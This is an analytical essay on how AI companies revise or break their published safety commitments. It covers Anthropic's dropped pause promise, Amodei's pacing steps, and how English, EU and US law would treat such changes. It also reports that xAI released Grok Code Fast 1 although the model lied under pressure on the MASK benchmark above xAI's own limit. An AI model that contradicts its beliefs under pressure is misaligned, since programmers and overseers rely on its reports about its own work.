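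Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It was withdrawing a promise in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged "has not yet arisen" but thought likely enough to prepare for.

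Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself. Admitting that a model had reached a new level could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the staff who assessed models had a motive to find that a model fell just short. This criticism is persuasive, and it applies to any promise where the person who made it also decides whether the condition that triggers it has been met.

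Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". But he wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

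Many people did get that impression, and Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic failed to correct it. Readers who saw only the headline promise have a stronger grievance than those who read the footnote. Anthropic's change log did not help the first group, because its entry for October 2024, when the company broadened the exception, describes the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

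The exception also weakens the case for abandoning the promise, because the old policy already let Anthropic respond if competitors raced ahead without safeguards. The change shifted the burden of proof. Before February 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and had to point to a competitor's conduct before lowering them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if it has a clear lead or its competitors strengthen theirs. When the evidence about competitors is unclear, as Anthropic expects it often to be, the new arrangement favours carrying on under the weaker safeguards.

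Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the revision, but they came to support it on balance. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, because using the exception would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic could also have kept the promise and tightened the exception, by requiring published evidence and an announcement each time it relied on a competitor's conduct. The company would still have been tempted, but it would have had to make its claim in public, about a particular model, when other people could dispute it.

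Something like that remains in the new risk reports. In each one, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its argument depends on competitors being just as dangerous, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, and the board and the trust must approve the report. In English legal terms, Anthropic has largely replaced a promise of a result with a promise of a procedure. Williams and Freund value the reports because no other company explained its decisions in such a structured way. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot.

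They also worry that a report admitting unacceptable risk will cause less alarm than a pause would have, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the world lost less in February 2026 than the wording of the old promise suggests.

### xAI and the honesty threshold

A company can also break a promise without revising it. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a risk management framework with an unusually precise criterion. The company would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise says it believes.

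About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. The model card, the document that reports a model's test results, showed that the model's dishonesty rate on MASK was above the limit. Anyone could find the breach by comparing two documents that xAI had published.

xAI stated its criterion for deploying systems in general, and could have added a one-sentence exception if it meant to exclude coding tools. The best defence of the release is that people use this model to write programs and seldom ask it about matters of fact, so its score on a test of honest conversation matters less. That may be true, but dishonesty is also a problem in a coding tool, because a programmer may rely on its reports about its own work.

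The threshold was lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed, but it was useful because it was a number. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty at an acceptable level, it could have released the same model and said that it had kept its promise. Other developers could therefore learn from the episode to avoid numbers, much as Michael Kerry feared that officials would learn from the courts to avoid clear statements.

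### What the law requires when a framework changes

When xAI released that model, no American law required a developer to follow its own framework. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write a framework for catastrophic risks, publish it, comply with it and review it at least once a year.

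A developer that makes a material (significant) modification to its framework must publish the new framework and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can sue under these provisions, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish what the law requires, making certain false or misleading statements about its risks, or not complying with its framework.

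SB 53 does not set a standard for the justification. A company that published nothing would clearly break the rule, and one that lied about its reasons might. But the law does not let the Attorney General reject an honest reason because it is weak, or restore the old framework. The company also has 30 days after the change to publish it, so the public may learn of it when the company is already acting on it. A developer in xAI's position would have to disclose that it had raised its limit on dishonesty, but it could release the model first and publish the new limit and its reasons a few weeks later.

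SB 53 may also not cover the promises the public knows best. Anthropic says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents, and Williams and Freund note that it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. If that is the framework the law refers to, Anthropic has to justify changes to it, but not necessarily changes to the better-known policy. This arrangement is lawful and has a practical advantage, since the company can be ambitious in one document and exact in the other. It also lets a company keep its legal obligations modest while getting public credit for its more ambitious promises.

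New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature amended it to follow California's model closely, including the rule that a developer who materially modifies its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and can be higher for later ones. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but they do not need its approval to change their frameworks.

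Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor is well placed to notice that a company has quietly stopped doing something it promised, but a compliance audit does not establish whether the company had a good reason to withdraw the promise.

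The EU goes further. Its AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to keep their frameworks up to date and to record how and why they changed them. Within five business days of confirming an updated framework, they must give it, normally without redactions, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

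The AI Office therefore sees more than a Californian reader does, and sees it sooner. The public may see less, because signatories only have to publish a summary of the framework, and only when this is necessary to deal with the risks.

The code does not expressly let officials veto a revision because its reasons are poor. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk and restrict the model's availability. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company weakened its framework so much that the framework no longer controlled the risks, the Commission could act even if the company had explained the change well. In the three American states, by contrast, a developer that explains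 its change honestly and follows the new framework has done most of what these rules require.

### Fresh promises in November 2026

Anthropic slowed down unilaterally nine months after saying that it could not commit to pausing alone. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposed legislation and described several steps the company was already taking. Amodei (2026) calls the company's steps first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

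The step that attracted most attention was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage in which Amodei explains the delay. He says that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

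Most of this describes what Anthropic had already done, and the part about the future is conditional. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He did not say how much progress would be enough, so Anthropic could start in January without breaking its word, regardless of how much progress it had made.

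He was also vague about when another restriction would end. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which he said were not yet good enough for more capable models. Any improvement would literally satisfy those words. The context suggests he meant improvement to the standard the company thinks such models require, but he did not publish that standard.

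The most precise commitment is that, for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not apply it "to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in full in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The commitment specifies a period, the event that starts it and a forbidden activity, and it uses the verb "will".

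Even so, Anthropic has considerable discretion over the waiting period. It decides which models advance the frontier and when training has finished, which can be unclear when a model is trained in several stages. Staff may still use the model for safety research, some of which also improves capabilities. Most importantly, Amodei says that the company is adopting the waiting period "as an experiment", but not for how long, so Anthropic could end it after one model without contradicting him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may instead lengthen the period over time.

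Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day wait hardly worth discussing. He calculates that if an AI that nobody can control is six model generations away, the policy would delay it by 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei holds that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

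*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who are also critical but find more value in the waiting period. In their model, keeping it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week delay in pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because other research continues. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch article, quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work will let the company recover "some (but far from all) of the delay".

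These numbers are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the experiment, which Anthropic can end at any time, matters more than the widely reported delay.

Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether Anthropic does what it says. A LessWrong commenter asked whether the company might simply have finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its computing power for later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. A better answer is that, according to CyberScoop, Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, access to its models similar to an employee's. If that access extends to records of how staff use the models, the evaluators could probably tell whether staff were using a new model for forbidden research on its third day.

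After writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, Amodei added another promise in brackets: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is broader than the promise Anthropic withdrew in February because it has no exception for reckless competitors. But it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the old policy at least tied a pause to published capability levels and safeguards.

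For now, these commitments are in an essay. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine the company for using a model too early, and Anthropic would have to publish a justification if it later shortened or dropped the wait. While the wait remains an experiment announced by the chief executive, Anthropic can probably end it without giving the state any reason.

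## A weakened AI commitment tested under each set of rules

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Critics said it had broken its word, and defenders replied that it had always kept the power to revise its policy. Courts have settled many such disputes between citizens and public bodies, but the people arguing about Anthropic have mostly relied on ethics and strategy rather than these cases. Except where a writer is named, the arguments below are extrapolations from the cases, and a judge might disagree with them.

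### Private companies and the courts

English courts sometimes find that a private body performs a public function, which makes it subject to judicial review. In *Datafin* (1987), a bidder in a contested takeover challenged the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, a private body that policed takeovers without statutory powers. The Court of Appeal held that judges could review the panel because it regulated an important market and the government had chosen to rely on it instead of creating its own regulator. In *Aga Khan* (1993), the same court refused to review the Jockey Club, which had disqualified the Aga Khan's filly from a race over a banned substance. The club dominated British racing, but it was not part of any system of government control. The Aga Khan had agreed to its rules by contract and could sue on that contract.

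An AI developer is more like the Jockey Club than the Takeover Panel, and it has an even stronger argument against judicial review because its safety framework governs only itself. That might change if a government gave up regulating AI and asked one developer to police the others.

For now, anyone enforcing a developer's promise has to use private law or consumer law. An employee or an outside evaluator can sue if the promise is a term of their contract. A statement to the public usually creates no contract, because readers give nothing in return, but a company can bind itself by asking them to do something. In 1892 the Court of Appeal made the manufacturer of the Carbolic Smoke Ball pay a customer £100, because the company had advertised that reward to anyone who used the product as directed and still caught influenza. In the United States, people who reasonably acted on a private promise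 can sometimes recover their losses without a contract. English law mostly lets them use such a promise only as a defence.

Regulators can also act against companies that mislead their customers. The US Federal Trade Commission can bring a case over a deceptive statement that would affect a reasonable customer's decisions. A company that changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone, so the commission would have a better case if the company never meant to keep its promise, or kept advertising the promise after dropping it. Under EU consumer law, a business can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct it claims to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect what people buy. A company's own safety framework may not count as a code of conduct.

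These laws help customers, employees and perhaps investors. But most people a dangerous model could harm have no contract with its developer and may never have used its products.

### The English test

Suppose Anthropic were a public agency, and an employee who had joined because of its promise to pause asked an English court to enforce that promise.

She would first need a clear promise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied until February 2026, said that if a new model was as capable as one that already needed stronger security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". That standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) covers theft by criminals and most other attackers outside governments. The promise is clear, but Anthropic activated those protections in May 2025, so this part of the promise no longer required a pause.

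The dispute is about the next level, which covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic required security against theft by governments "at minimum" for these models, but it had not worked out the details. It did promise to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. A judge could fairly read this as a definite promise not to pass a threshold without any safeguards, even though Anthropic had not yet specified them.

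Anthropic would point to its power to amend the policy. That alone should not defeat the claim, because every public body can change its policies, including the health authority that promised Pamela Coughlan a home. The footnote about competitors without equivalent safeguards even helps the employee's claim a little, because a company that names one situation in which it may lower its safeguards implies that it will otherwise keep them.

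*Bhatt Murphy* is a bigger problem for her, because it requires a specific undertaking that a policy will continue, and Anthropic never gave one. Judges are also reluctant to find that a body has limited its own freedom to act. In the farmers' case, the High Court reasoned that a binding promise to consult could have restricted how the government managed the public finances. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a promise by an agency that has to respond to a fast-moving technology.

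The employee might also rely on what Anthropic's staff said. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected several examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic even if it later wanted to change course. Hubinger has since explained, in the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, that he meant the conditions were clear, not that the company could never change them.

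A court would probably give these conversations little weight. In *HI*, the Upper Tribunal held the Home Office to a presenting officer's statements because such officers speak for the department in appeals. Anthropic's researchers had no such role, and anyone who had read the policy knew that the board had to approve changes. The parish councillors in Grantchester lost partly for a similar reason. The evidence would be much better if the chief executive had written to a job applicant promising that the company would pause.

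There is also little public evidence that anyone relied on the promise. One commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3* wrote that many people had, for example when making career decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it. English law does not require reliance, but a judge would want the same specifics before calling the change unfair. If the employee had turned down another job after a written assurance, her case would be a little like Coughlan's.

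If the judge did find a clear promise, Anthropic would have to justify dropping it. Its main reason was that pausing alone could let less careful companies take the lead. This is close to what English judges call a macro-political decision, since it concerns a whole industry and a court cannot easily predict how other developers would react to a pause. But judges also defer on such decisions because voters can remove ministers. Voters do not choose Anthropic's board, so an agency run the same way would deserve less deference.

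The result would probably depend on how strictly the judge reviewed the decision. Under the approach in *Finucane*, Anthropic would need only to have acted in good faith and on genuine policy grounds, and it had announced the change openly and given its reasons. The employee could reply that the timing was suspicious. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could replace a junior researcher. The change then removed the requirement to make a full safety case at that level. But Anthropic had also published a report on 10 February about the risk that its newest model would commit sabotage, which makes it harder to argue that it was avoiding the subject.

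Anthropic would have more trouble with the proportionality test from *Nadarajah*, because it could have kept the promise and used the footnote if a reckless competitor appeared. It also admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its best answer is Karnofsky's argument that the old requirements were already distorting its safety work.

Even if the employee won, she could not expect the court to order a pause. Anthropic had concluded that its newest model had not reached even the junior researcher level, so nothing had triggered the promise. The court could quash version 3.0, which would bring back version 2.2 until Anthropic reconsidered. As in *Bibi*, the company would then have to take its promise into account and give reasons if it still decided to drop the promise.

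### The EU test

EU judges would start with Anthropic's reasons for the change. An institution that adopts a general measure can explain it in general terms, and Anthropic gave much more detail when it announced version 3.0. It wrote that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left the real danger unclear. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. An EU court would very probably find these reasons sufficient for the main change.

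A claimant could still challenge the reason Anthropic gave. To show how difficult the safeguards were, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes its highest security level, the fifth, as "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the security standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation corresponds to the fourth level. This objection concerns whether the reason was good, which EU courts treat separately from whether the institution gave a reason.

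Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy without explaining why in the new version. A court might annul that change, but Anthropic could then make it again with a paragraph of explanation. The company could not rely on Karnofsky's post to supply missing reasons, because he wrote there that the views were his own. In *PB v SRB*, the Court of Justice did not accept that an employee could infer an agency's reasons from a separate committee's opinion.

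A claim to the promise itself would be weaker than in England, because the test in EU law is whether a prudent and alert person could have foreseen the change. Anthropic had already revised the policy three times, and some critics had expected it to give way. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, as saying he never had the faintest confidence in the policy. It seems unfair that one person's accurate warning could defeat the claim of someone else who believed the company, but the test allows it.

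A transitional period would be a more modest request. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. Most readers did not need time to adjust, but outside evaluators who had designed tests around the old thresholds might have. By analogy with *Forum 187*, the case about Belgian coordination centres, a court could have made Anthropic finish assessing any model it was already testing under the old rules. This would have added little work for the company, since it was already writing sabotage reports for its most capable models. But the court would probably refuse, because Anthropic had not told evaluators that its thresholds would stay the same, whereas the Commission had approved the Belgian tax regime twice.

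### The US test

An American court would ask whether Anthropic knew it was changing its position, and Anthropic clearly did. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it wrote that its approach "represents a change from our previous RSP". It also gave reasons and thought the new policy was better. Under the *Fox* ruling, that would normally be enough.

But an agency must explain itself more fully when it contradicts its earlier findings. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it wrote that the robust safeguards in the old policy might be "outright impossible" without collective action. It added that it had recognised from the beginning that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. A judge would want to know what the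 company had learned in those nine months, or whether it had been too optimistic in version 2.2.

*Regents*, the case about ending deportation relief for people who had arrived as children, would cause Anthropic more difficulty. The government lost that case because it had not considered a narrower change or the people who had relied on the programme. Anthropic considered one alternative, defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. In its announcement, it did not discuss keeping the promise together with the existing exception, or mention anyone who had relied on the promise. The amendment clause would not excuse these omissions, because the government lost *Regents* even though the programme expressly conferred no rights.

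The employee might therefore win in the United States after losing in England, even though US courts give official promises less protection. But she would not gain much, because Anthropic could adopt version 3.0 again with a few more pages about alternatives and reliance.

### xAI's unamended framework

xAI's case is simpler because the company released Grok Code Fast 1 above its own limit on dishonesty without first changing its framework. Nobody has to decide whether xAI could have adopted a weaker limit. The question is whether it could ignore the limit it had.

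If xAI were an English public body, the principle from *Lumba* would require it to follow its published limit unless it had a good reason for an exception. xAI might argue that honest conversation matters less in a coding tool, but only if this was its reason at the time. Under *Dansk Rørindustri*, EU judges would also expect the company to explain the exception and to treat similar models alike.

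US law would probably be more favourable to xAI. The *Accardi* rule requires agencies to follow their binding regulations, but a voluntary framework is more like the staff manual in *Schweiker v. Hansen*, which had no legal force. California has since required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

An English court could quash the decision to release the model. xAI could then raise its limit and release the model again, but it would first have to state publicly that it now accepted more dishonesty.

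A company can also break a rule and then amend it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months in its new policy. It thought that rushing made the tests worse, which is a good reason for the new rule, but the tests were still late under the rule that applied when it ran them.

### Arguments for binding promises

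A developer is most tempted to weaken a safeguard when it is about to become burdensome. If the developer can drop its promise at that point, the promise gives little protection. Repeated changes also give people less reason to believe the next promise, even if the company means it. Ruben Bloom, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Later the company's case for its safety rested on the scaling policy, and then it weakened that too. Losing people's trust would hurt Anthropic in particular, because it wants other developers and governments to cooperate on safety.

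The critics want Anthropic to face consequences for breaking a promise that brought it goodwill. Few of them want anyone to force the company to pause regardless of the outcome. Mowshowitz says essentially nobody takes this view, and Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

Judicial review is poorly suited to this, because a judge usually either upholds a decision or quashes it. Contract law is better suited, since a party can break a contract and pay damages. A developer could copy this by agreeing in advance to pay a large sum to an independent safety fund if it weakens a listed commitment. It could still change course, but would do so only if it thought the change was worth the money.

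Some evidence suggests that firm requirements affect what a company does. Karnofsky writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made it so hard to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work depended on many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. The company had a fairly good idea of how to reach that goal, but Karnofsky found the goals for the next level "daunting and abstract". Staff could try long shots that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements did not apply soon.

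He also thinks that firm requirements can misdirect effort. Anthropic worked hard to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on stolen models led the company to neglect duller improvements that would have protected against many kinds of attack. If a court could have enforced the old policy, Anthropic would have found it harder to correct such a mistake.

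Companies may also promise less if their promises are binding. Karnofsky writes that if he had thought the first policies would be hard to loosen, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design. His account supports Michael Kerry's prediction about cautious officials better than the tax documents do, because he helped develop the idea of such policies. Still, a modest promise that a company keeps may reduce risk more than an ambitious one that it drops before the promise applies.

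### Arguments for a duty to give reasons

If a developer only has to explain its changes, it can correct mistakes quickly, and its readers can help. After version 3.0 came out, readers told Anthropic that one of its thresholds was ambiguous. The threshold referred to a model that could "compress two years" of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of AI progress.

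However, a good writer can justify almost any change. Anthropic's announcement is unusually candid about what went wrong, but a less honest company could publish something that reads just as well. Courts can deal with this by checking an agency's reasons against the evidence and refusing to accept reasons it adds later. Readers of a company's website cannot demand its internal documents, and California's Attorney General cannot reject a justification just because it is weak.

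Published reasons can still limit what a company does next. Anthropic said it could not promise the strongest safeguards because other developers might not adopt them. If a law required every developer to adopt them, Anthropic would have to restore the promise or find another reason not to. Outsiders can also compare Anthropic's published statements from 2025 and 2026 on whether the safeguards were achievable.

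The reasons would be more useful if someone outside the company had to assess them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic lets the external reviewers of its risk reports publish their disagreements, as long as they do not reveal confidential information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for such a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic could ask the same reviewers to comment on changes to the policy.

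### Notice, lapse clauses and narrower promises

The simplest improvement would be to give notice before weakening a commitment. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, but did not specify how long before. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic publish them on the day they take effect. If Anthropic gave a month's notice, employees and evaluators could object while the old rule still applied.

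This would have helped in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by employees who can access the systems that run its models. It activated the standard the same month. The company argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main dangers did not depend on it. The argument may be right, but outsiders had little time to question it.

A month's delay could be harmful if a safeguard itself turned out to be dangerous, so the delay requirement would need an exception for emergencies. It should also apply only when a developer weakens its rules. If a developer had to wait a month before tightening a rule, it could rush to train a model under the old one, much as the court in *EBA* expected a rush of applications if the government announced that its Afghan scheme was about to close.

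A lapse clause could deal with competitors more precisely. In Germany, a written assurance stops binding an authority if the facts or the law change so much that the authority would not have given it had it foreseen the change. A developer could promise to pause unless the facts change in ways it names in advance, such as a competitor releasing an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards.

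METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, suggested something similar in 2023, in a passage he quotes in *responsible scaling policy v3*. METR said a developer might carry on because other developers were reckless, but only after trying every other way to prevent the danger. The developer should also tell its employees, its board and the state that its own work was no longer safe.

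Anthropic's promise probably would not have lapsed in February 2026 under a clause like this. The company said the political climate had changed, but Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. A German authority that changes its mind about the same facts remains bound. The clause would therefore have blocked a revision that Williams and Freund support on balance.

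To avoid this, a developer could combine the lapse clause with a slower process for correcting mistakes, one that requires, for example, three months' notice and an outside body's approval. The same body should decide whether the named facts have changed, because the developer would benefit from finding that they have.

Firm promises are easier to make to small, named groups. In versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised in identical words not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, so this promise survived the rewrite that removed the pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy.

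These promises resemble the one made to Coughlan. The company makes them to a limited group because it wants their help, and an employee who relies on them to report a breach takes a serious risk. Keeping them may embarrass the company but should otherwise be a small burden. The company could also put them in contracts, which a court could enforce without deciding whether an AI company performs a public function.

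Anthropic can currently amend these promises like the rest of its policy. It should at least exempt people who have already acted on a promise from later changes to it, so that an employee who reports a breach in March keeps her protection if the policy changes in April. An evaluator who turns down other work to spend a year reviewing a company's models could ask for guaranteed access for that year.

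This would make it easier for people who know a model is dangerous to speak up, but it wouldn't stop the developer from releasing it. Regulators, customers or the company's own board would still have to act on the warning.
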